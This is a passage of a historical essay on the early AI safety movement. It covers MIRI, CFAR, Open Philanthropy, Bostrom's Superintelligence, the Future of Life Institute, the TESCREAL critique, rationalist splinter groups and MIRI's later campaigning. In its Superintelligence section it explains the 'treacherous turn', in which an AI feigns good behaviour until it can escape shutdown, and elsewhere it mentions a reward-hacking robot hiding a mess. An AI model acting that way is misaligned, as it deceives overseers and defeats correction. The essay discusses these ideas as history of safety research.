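The mathematics was interesting, but it was unclear whether it would make any real AI safer. Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about this in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety from the start. Yudkowsky had never had much hope in giving safety results to the builders of such a system shortly before they finished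 it. He wanted a project that had taken the danger seriously from the beginning, though it did not have to be "in MIRI's basement".

Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to come first. He thought designers might be able to add it later, given enough technical research. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a Friendly AI to include a vision program of the kind Google might build in ten or twenty years, which would learn from data in ways nobody could follow in detail. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about components that only formed beliefs about the world, but he worried about those that chose actions, most of all those that decided how the AI would change itself.

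They also disagreed about testing. Yudkowsky said that if you draw from a barrel a thousand times, you learn a lot about the next draw, provided it comes from the same barrel. But a superintelligence, he argued, would be in circumstances that no earlier test had covered. Steinhardt answered that a system that could suddenly go so badly wrong would probably not have worked well in the first place.

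Muehlhauser's forecast was right, since the leading systems of 2026 are products of machine learning. This makes MIRI's choice of mathematics look odd, because MIRI was preparing for a kind of AI that its own director didn't expect to come first. He had other reasons for the choice, such as attracting very able people who might then think about strategy too.

### CFAR's workshops

CFAR's main product was a four-day residential workshop, which cost about $3,900 with food and lodging. Most had around 25 to 32 participants, many of them programmers or students. Instructors taught techniques such as these:

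- Trigger-action plans tie a habit to a definite cue, for example "when I sit down at my desk, I'll open the report before my email".
- To test a plan, you imagine that it has already failed and ask what went wrong.
- In "goal factoring", you list your reasons for doing something and look for a better way to achieve each.
- If a problem matters, you spend five minutes by the clock trying to solve it.
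- In "double crux", two people who disagree look for a further question whose answer would change both their minds.

CFAR also ran SPARC, a free summer camp for secondary-school students who were good at mathematics. Timelines Wiki counts seven main CFAR workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. By July 2017 the workshops had 909 alumni.

CFAR tried to measure whether its workshops worked. It ran a small randomised trial in 2012 but was slow to publish the results because it thought the sample was too small to be very informative. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* describes a larger study, in which CFAR surveyed people shortly before a workshop and again about a year later. Of 196 people, 135 completed both surveys. They had become slightly happier and more conscientious, and were more satisfied with their work (by 0.36 standard deviations, the largest improvement). They also reported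 finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Their incomes and working hours had not changed.

The study had no control group, because creating one would have required CFAR to turn away willing customers for a year. The average participant was just under 27, an age at which careers often improve anyway. People may also be more likely to sign up when they feel stuck, and most people who feel stuck eventually feel better. Keys discussed both problems, along with the risk that people had told CFAR what it wanted to hear.

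The results on reasoning were the most disappointing. CFAR tested for four common errors, but on three of the tests it couldn't detect the error even among people who hadn't yet attended. The fourth test was this puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study doesn't show that people reasoned any better after the workshop, though it is decent evidence that they were glad they had come.

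In July 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. It had doubts about CFAR's management, but thought a 2015 summer programme had done relatively well at recruiting staff for MIRI. That December, four years after the Institute had separated the teaching from the work on AI, Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety, which meant its teaching would openly serve that work. Some supporters had valued CFAR because it didn't favour any particular cause.

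### The new institutes

Three new organisations took up existential or global catastrophic risks:

- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, began in 2011. Its founders, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, came from academic risk analysis and also studied nuclear war and other dangers.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dates from 2012. The philosopher Huw Price founded it with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, after Tallinn told Price in a Copenhagen taxi that he thought he was as likely to die from an accident with AI as from cancer or heart disease.
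- The Future of Life Institute began in the Boston area in 2014. Its founders were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and, again, Tallinn.

The new organisations sometimes attracted publicity before funding. Newspapers around the world covered the Cambridge centre in November 2012, but a few months later a commenter on *The Singularity Wars* pointed out that it still had no money.

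The institutes warning about AI at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT had largely got the idea from the same few people, though an outsider might have thought they had reached the same conclusion independently. Tallinn, who funded both MIRI and the new centres, had learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's writing. Krakovna was active in Boston's rationalist group, and CFAR later used the Future of Life Institute as a case study of its own influence.

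MIRI was happy with this arrangement, and in its plan for the rest of 2014 it left most public outreach to the Oxford and Cambridge centres, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell (MIRI, 2014).

### Effective altruism takes up AI risk

Effective altruism started with global poverty. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charities that do a lot of good per pound. This seemed at first to have little in common with Friendly AI, because a malaria charity could count the bed nets it handed out, while MIRI had no way to show that its work had saved anyone.

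Effective altruists choose between causes by asking how large a problem is, how many people already work on it and how much difference extra work would make. By Bostrom's numbers, extinction looked like the largest problem, and very few people were working on AI safety, so the remaining hard question was how much difference extra work would make. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about small probabilities in 2010, wrote his 2013 doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future and later joined Open Philanthropy.

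The groups also shared people and offices. In Oxford, effective altruist organisations worked in the same building as Bostrom's institute. In California, many LessWrong members already gave to charities that GiveWell recommended. In 2013, another commenter on *The Singularity Wars* called the "efficient charity world" the closest relative of MIRI and CFAR.

Some people who had joined the movement to help the poor did not welcome the change. In August 2015 the movement held a conference at Google's headquarters, where Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, discussed AI. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who supported effective altruism, complained afterwards that AI had crowded out global poverty and that the case for prioritising it relied on vast future populations and on probabilities nobody could know. Karnofsky had made much the same objection in 2010, but the movement's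 most important grant-maker was now moving towards AI.

### Superintelligence

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. LessWrong readers already knew much of the argument, and the book discusses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at length. Bostrom's main contribution was to organise the ideas, name them and say where he was unsure.

For example, he described a system's rate of improvement during an intelligence explosion as the "optimisation power" applied to it (roughly, the amount of skilled effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Hanson and Yudkowsky had in effect been arguing about these two quantities, which nobody could measure.

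Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky had rejected this claim in 2000 but later came to accept it. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in reply to people such as Goertzel who wanted to build early systems and watch how they behaved. An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while its makers could still shut it down or change it, and it would do so until it was strong enough not to need their approval. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good goals than it looks, at least for a system clever enough to understand its position.

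The book became a bestseller. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended the book. The retrospective *What just happened*, by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, describes the book as an attempt to make the risk from AGI a prestigious concern. If that was the aim, the book achieved it sooner among business leaders than among AI researchers.

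### Puerto Rico and Musk's money

In the first days of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people from the older groups. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists MIRI as a co-organiser. Musk, Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's founders attended. The organisers kept the press out so researchers could discuss the subject without worrying about headlines.

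An open letter followed within days. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An attached list of research topics began with unemployment, the law and self-driving cars, then covered verification, security and keeping control of very capable systems. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Horvitz, Norvig, Hassabis and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook.

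*Creating Friendly AI* could not have attracted those signatures. The moderate wording that drew them made the subject respectable, but it also makes a signature weak evidence of what the signer thought of superintelligence. LeCun has remained one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, said in 2015 that worrying about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

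On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, about twenty times the Singularity Institute's annual spending when Karnofsky first looked into it. In July the Future of Life Institute awarded nearly $7 million to 37 projects, including $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. MIRI received $250,000, and CFAR received $111,757 for a workshop for promising AI students. Most of the money went to university researchers, so a young academic could now list an AI safety grant on a CV.

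Musk's concern also led him to found OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in December 2015, to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. *What just happened* quotes an email in which Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The retrospective treats this as a sign that the effort to win over powerful people had gone badly wrong. Like DeepMind, OpenAI employed people who worked on safety while it raced to build the AGI that worried them.

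### The progress of machine learning

All this happened while AI was getting much better. In 2012 a neural network won a contest to identify what was in photographs, with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. In 2013 DeepMind showed a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and in March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol at Go.

The best way to judge how much this mattered is probably to compare *Superintelligence* with *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume in which Yudkowsky had made much of the same case. Bostrom edited the 2008 volume and Oxford University Press published both books, but the earlier one attracted little attention from AI researchers or billionaires. The comparison isn't perfect, because a whole book by one author is easier to notice than a chapter. But it's hard to believe that *Superintelligence* would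 have done as well in 2008, when many AI researchers found their own progress disappointing.

Progress in machine learning would not have been enough on its own either. It could easily have led people to worry only about jobs, surveillance and weapons, as many did. Most of the researchers responsible for the advances were not the ones warning about extinction, and Karnofsky said that meeting AI researchers and hearing about the Puerto Rico conference had changed his mind. It seems likely that the progress made people willing to listen, and that Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute already had arguments to present to them.

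By 2016 the concern was common among researchers, though usually mild. Katja Grace, whose AI Impacts project MIRI supported, and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of them, 352 people, answered. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. About 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 12% a lower one.

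The research was also changing. In June 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depended on seeing no mess. These were versions of problems the Institute had discussed for years, but in a form that engineers could run experiments on.

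### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review some of MIRI's recent papers. They assessed the quality of the mathematical results and whether the research, which MIRI called "agent foundations", would reduce the risk from AI if it succeeded.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its programme had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. It likened MIRI's output to what an unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000 that year, acknowledging that the reviewers might be wrong about such unusual work and crediting MIRI with having drawn attention to the problem early. The same year it gave about $5.5 million to a new centre for AI safety under Russell at Berkeley.

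In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published *Logical Induction*, a paper on how to be uncertain about mathematics. You might reasonably give a 10% chance that some far-off digit of pi is a 7, although the digit is already fixed. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. The researchers imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a ticket pays a dollar if its statement is true. They looked for prices that no efficient trading strategy could exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. They proved that a program can produce such prices and that it will learn to give sensible odds on statements long before it can prove them, though it is far too slow to use.

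In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million, with a grant of $3.75 million over three years. It explained that this was partly because a leading machine-learning academic had reviewed *Logical Induction* very favourably. It was also now funding many other safety researchers, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others. This second reason had nothing to do with MIRI's own work. Nor does one excellent paper refute the first review, because a theorem can be deep and still be of little help with neural networks. Open Philanthropy nevertheless continued to fund MIRI, and by July 2022 its grants came to more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum.

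### MIRI stops publishing most of its work

MIRI also had donors other than Open Philanthropy. Cryptocurrency prices rose steeply in 2017, and the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a surge of donations from cryptocurrency owners, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that its researchers would keep new results inside the organisation unless they specifically decided to release them. He said that MIRI had started new lines of research in 2017, and that insights into how to build an AI people could understand might also help others build a dangerous one sooner. He also wanted researchers to be able to think without constantly considering whether an idea was safe to share or how to explain it to outsiders. MIRI still published some work, such as that autumn's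 *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated series on the problems facing a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

The policy made sense if MIRI was likely to discover something dangerous. But it left outsiders no better able to judge the work than Karnofsky had been in 2011. MIRI had since gained credibility by letting other people read its mathematics, and the 2017 grant depended partly on a paper that an outsider could judge. In late 2020 MIRI said the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The secrecy still bothered a reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, who asked for a list of what MIRI had produced in recent years and what it had cost.

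## 2018 to 2026: how scholars and members judge the early groups

Few outsiders had reason to study the AI safety groups while they were small and poor. By 2022 the groups had billionaire donors and sympathisers throughout the AI industry. Social scientists began to ask how a few mailing lists and a blog had gained so much influence, and members asked whether the early strategy had worked.

### AI safety as an "epistemic community"

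In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society then at Princeton, began a study of the field with four colleagues. They first looked at grants made by the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, and he later went to prison for fraud. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled asking the others why their work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew.

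Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruitment and research support each other. They open with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community behind these choices also influences what companies and governments think about AI.

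Ahmed gave more detail on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Recruits came mostly from computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The field had its own funders, think tanks and polling organisations. Many people posted research on forums without peer review, and others built on it very quickly because the subject seemed urgent.

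Some of this was already true by 2010. LessWrong members had the Sequences as common reading, and the Singularity Institute published most of its research without academic peer review. But the career advice, large prizes and access to governments came later. In 2012, most LessWrong members neither worked on AI nor ranked it as the most likely catastrophe. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community with much more money and a clearer common purpose than the early one.

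Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how closed the field is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They found that 83.1% of co-author ties were between researchers in the same field. Ethics researchers were nearly as likely as safety researchers to work within their own field. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the fields are probably less separate than they appear from co-authorship alone.

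The early groups' habit of discussing their doubts openly may have lasted better than their habit of working without referees. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten papers on how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and Navaie coded them alone.

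Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built a system outside academia escaped some of its problems but may also have lost some of its strengths. In the 2000s they had little choice, because hardly any university would have paid anyone to work on Friendly AI.

The critics had a similar problem. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Some of the papers had been hard to get published, and earlier reviewers had called some too negative or too quick to generalise about people. The editors thought those reviewers were protecting the powerful. They may have been right, but having fellow critics review the papers was not a good way to check.

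### Transhumanism and eugenics

The same issue contained a much more hostile paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Torres is a philosopher who had spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a hope of spreading through space and merging with machines, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Their argument goes roughly like this:

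1. "First-wave" eugenicists in the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, sometimes through forced sterilisation.
2. "Second-wave" eugenicists hoped to do it through genetic technology and the choices of individual parents. Transhumanism belongs to this tradition. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society.
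3. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism or shared its members, and they kept its interest in IQ and its hope of utopia.
4. People from these movements founded and funded the companies that are trying to build AGI.
5. Nobody can properly test a system meant for every purpose, so engineers should build systems for particular tasks instead.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became such a dominant goal. Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper for readers interested in AI ethics. Globaia's simplified version includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these movements holds all of the views.

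The evidence supports Gebru and Torres's claim that the groups shared members. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both Extropians in the 1990s, and the same people were later involved in the Singularity Institute, LessWrong and effective altruism. But they disagreed about what to do. Moravec was content for machines to replace humanity, Goertzel wanted to build AGI and study it, and Yudkowsky came to think that building it could kill everyone. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both the enthusiasts and the pessimists to the same ideologies. If so, the ideologies alone can't explain why some people found AI companies while others campaign to close them.

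There is also some evidence of shared doctrine. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* discusses a 1996 email to the Extropians in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and called the email disgusting. His 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to arrive before this could matter. *Superintelligence* estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by at most 11.5 points. Ahmed also called such passages eugenicist in the Overthink interview.

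These passages support a link between some of the leading writers and eugenics. They do little to undermine the argument that a machine with the wrong goals could be dangerous, because that argument doesn't depend on heredity. Some of the worry about AI also came from outside transhumanism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

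The early groups inherited one doctrine from transhumanism, that humanity ought to become something greater, and Bostrom built it into his definition of existential risk. But people can want to prevent extinction without accepting that doctrine.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist Ozy Brennan questioned whether the label is informative. Brennan treats cosmism as a near-synonym for Extropianism, so even the count of seven ideologies is doubtful. In another reply, published in 2023, James Hughes, a former head of the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh compared the theory to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism had always had a left wing. Torres told Hendrix that the leftists had not contributed significantly to the movement behind the race for AGI. That is a fair answer about influence, but it narrows the theory from transhumanism as a whole to one faction.

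Torres also thought that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". DeepMind's history gives this some support, because its founders reached Thiel through the Singularity Summit. But Turing, Good and Minsky had all written about such machines decades earlier, and companies would probably have noticed the commercial value of general language models anyway. The early groups may have made the race start earlier without being necessary for it.

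*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) took the argument further by classifying 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, which Silva attributes partly to the field's intellectual roots. But the study put each paper in a single category and defined ethics to include discrimination, so a paper mainly about racism would have counted as ethics. Some of the result comes from that definition, but strikingly few safety papers mentioned race even in passing.

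### Historians and journalists

Two historians of ideas have described the same development with less focus on blame. Apolline Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021) traces transhumanism from the Extropians' hopes of endless growth to Bostrom's fear of losing everything. Despite this change, both the Extropians and Bostrom thought an enormous future was possible, and the more they expected from it, the worse extinction looked.

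Thomas Moynihan goes back much further in *X-Risk* (2020), arguing that people could only start to fear human extinction after the Enlightenment, when they stopped assuming that the universe would always contain minds and moral value. In a religious apocalypse, God's judgment reveals the meaning of the world's history, whereas extinction leaves nobody for whom anything could have a meaning. This weakens the comparison with religion that Geraci and others had made, at least for the fear of extinction. Moynihan worked with Bostrom's institute, so he had some reason to see its concerns as the result of a long intellectual advance.

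Journalists have disagreed about whether the groups' strange hopes should count against their warnings. Tom Chivers began *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) with a rationalist who told him he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Chivers spent time with the members, liked them, and concluded that the risk deserved serious attention. Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that uploading, settling the galaxy and superintelligence rest on bad science and give billionaires an excuse to ignore present problems. His physics arguments weaken the hope of vast populations in space more than the claim that a capable AI could do serious harm on Earth.

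The New York Times reporter Cade Metz also compared belief in the Singularity to religion while researching a book. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, one speaker answers that Kurzweil's work fits the comparison much better than Yudkowsky's, yet never had the same effect. This is probably partly because Kurzweil's readers could buy his books or attend a conference, while Yudkowsky's also had meetups, shared houses, a problem to work on and a website where they could argue every day.

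### Did the community breed cults?

In August 2025 Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, examined a more serious accusation. Brennan interviewed ten people who had belonged to, or been close to, various groups on the edge of the rationalist community, and also spoke to people who remembered its early years. Brennan knew many of them personally, which brought unusual frankness but some risk of bias. The article says that the community has hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and names three:

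- The Zizians were a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists around a blogger called Ziz. Brennan links them to six violent deaths.
- Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, taught that people make all their choices for hidden selfish reasons.
- Leverage Research was an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology.

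At Leverage, researchers diagrammed one another's beliefs and goals in sessions that could last hours. Some came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons". The term began as a metaphor, but some researchers grew increasingly convinced that the occult was real. Even when deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries, researchers had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

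Brennan partly blames the Sequences, which seemed to promise that readers could learn to think better, solve their problems and join a small elite that would shape humanity's future. The promise appealed most to people with serious problems, who often had nowhere else to go. A woman interviewed in Magzter's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With the AI Apocalypse*, who had read the Harry Potter novel four times in her teens, likewise said it appealed to "smart outsiders". Brennan doesn't accuse Yudkowsky of wanting followers, and notes that he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and has kept his distance from community-building.

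Other people joined for the same reasons and did well. Mike Blume was lonely, depressed and out of work when he came to Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned there, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity. Other residents of well-functioning groups remembered learning to drive, writing essays and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. People in and around the troubled groups remembered tense ten-hour conversations, including one about whether eating the last chip showed a selfish intention to let down one's comrades.

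Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs, rather than isolation or bullying, were the main cause. Rationalists admire people who take an idea seriously and act on it even if it means breaking ordinary rules. That is dangerous if the idea is wrong, and more dangerous still if they got it from someone else. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists also hand their thinking over to others, "but not to the typical authorities". Several interviewees blamed consequentialism too, since the prospect of human extinction can seem to justify almost anything.

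Some of Brennan's own evidence suggests that daily life mattered as well as beliefs. Within Leverage, the team setting up a cryptocurrency worked fairly normally, while teams that spent their time examining one another's minds did not. The cryptocurrency team could check whether its product worked, but the others had no clear way to tell when they had finished. Brennan advises people to find projects with some outside measure of success, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have friends who aren't rationalists.

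One interviewee suggested that rationalists have no more abuse and violence than other people, just stranger reasons for it. Nobody has done the study needed to settle this, which would have to count harmful groups among a similar number of young people in the Bay Area who had moved away from home and shared houses.

The Zizians are the extreme case. In 2019 police arrested Ziz, whose legal surname is LaSota, and three others at a masked protest outside a CFAR reunion. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, the landlord of several members in California, survived a sword attack and shot dead one of his alleged attackers, who belonged to the group. At the end of that year another member's parents were killed in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025, before he could testify, and three days later a border patrol agent and a member of the group died in a gunfight in Vermont.

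In August 2025 the Associated Press reported that federal prosecutors would seek the death penalty for Teresa Youngblut, the surviving suspect in the Vermont shooting. Maximilian Snyder was then awaiting trial for Lind's murder, and LaSota was in jail in Maryland on lesser charges. At that point no court had convicted anyone of the killings.

According to Brennan, the Zizians believed in a version of decision theory that requires people always to escalate when threatened. It resembles the idea behind Roko's basilisk. The policy might prevent threats, but only if other people know that its followers will fight to the death over any threat. A landlord who wants his rent or a police officer who stops a car knows nothing about this decision theory, so the policy doesn't deter them and gets people killed.

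The Zizians' views were not LessWrong's, and Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of reasoning in 2008, arguing that people should keep some absolute rules even when faced with a clever argument for breaking them, because human minds so easily invent excuses. Brennan wants the community to talk about such rules again. But the Sequences also taught readers to trust careful reasoning over the opinions of most people, and it is hard to teach that without attracting some people who reason badly.

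### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. According to the closing statement, the philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom left the university and blamed bureaucracy, while the faculty explained little in public.

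Critics pointed to the 1996 email and to the institute's ties with effective altruism, whose reputation had been badly damaged by Bankman-Fried's downfall. Neither can have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before FTX collapsed or Bostrom published his apology, but both may have made the faculty less willing to rescue the institute. Bostrom says that the university investigated the email and concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist.

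In a final report on the institute, Anders Sandberg described a fast-moving group that fitted badly into a slow organisation. He also admitted that its members had put too little effort into university politics and relations with the faculty. The institute had made existential risk a respectable academic subject, but it depended on colleagues who could withdraw their support.

The institute may have succeeded in spreading its ideas even though it closed. By 2024 people from the institute worked at AI companies and other research centres, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun there, had been independent for three years. Supporters regretted losing a place where a philosopher could spend years on a question that nobody else had asked, while critics such as Torres thought Oxford's name had given a small group's odd beliefs more authority than they deserved.

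### MIRI turns to campaigning

After MIRI admitted in 2020 that its main research had largely failed, Yudkowsky began to despair openly. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems, and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre to enforce it. That autumn MIRI chose Malo Bourgon as its new chief executive. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical safety research, because it considered that research very unlikely to succeed in time.

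Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training and don't understand what they have grown. Training rewards useful behaviour, but the resulting system may want something quite different. Yudkowsky's old example is that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people use contraception. The book argues that a superintelligence with strange goals would take the resources people need, and that nobody would get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

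The book proposes the kind of specific, enforceable rule that Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name in 2003, and MIRI's campaign is much like the public movement Hibbard wanted. Yudkowsky could say in his defence that there was little to regulate in 2003, when nobody knew that the most capable systems would need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Governments can count these chips, which makes a rule easier to enforce than any Hibbard could have written.

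Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, complained in her review that the argument still needs a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. This matters because gradual progress would give people chances to learn from smaller failures. The authors reply that even gradual progress must eventually produce the first system strong enough to take over, and that tests on weaker systems may not show how it will behave.

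The turn to campaigning also revived the question of whether MIRI had made things worse. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind to get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and had reason to exaggerate, but the first two claims fit the record. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a defender of MIRI argued that its attempt to solve the technical problem, as distinct from such side effects, had not made the situation significantly worse. He asked whether anyone would prefer that no competent, funded team had tried. He thought Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI had done more damage.

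Many of the people in the field interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) criticised MIRI, although all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer, so the interviews are better evidence of its reputation than of its mistakes.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community raised the alarm too early, before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. It also suggests that a violent attack, which the campaign group PauseAI condemned, may have been a foreseeable result. The early groups had looked for brilliant recruits and rich donors, partly because they expected a small team to solve the problem. A treaty needs support from voters and governments in several countries, and MIRI began to address them only after it had given up on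 the small-team approach.
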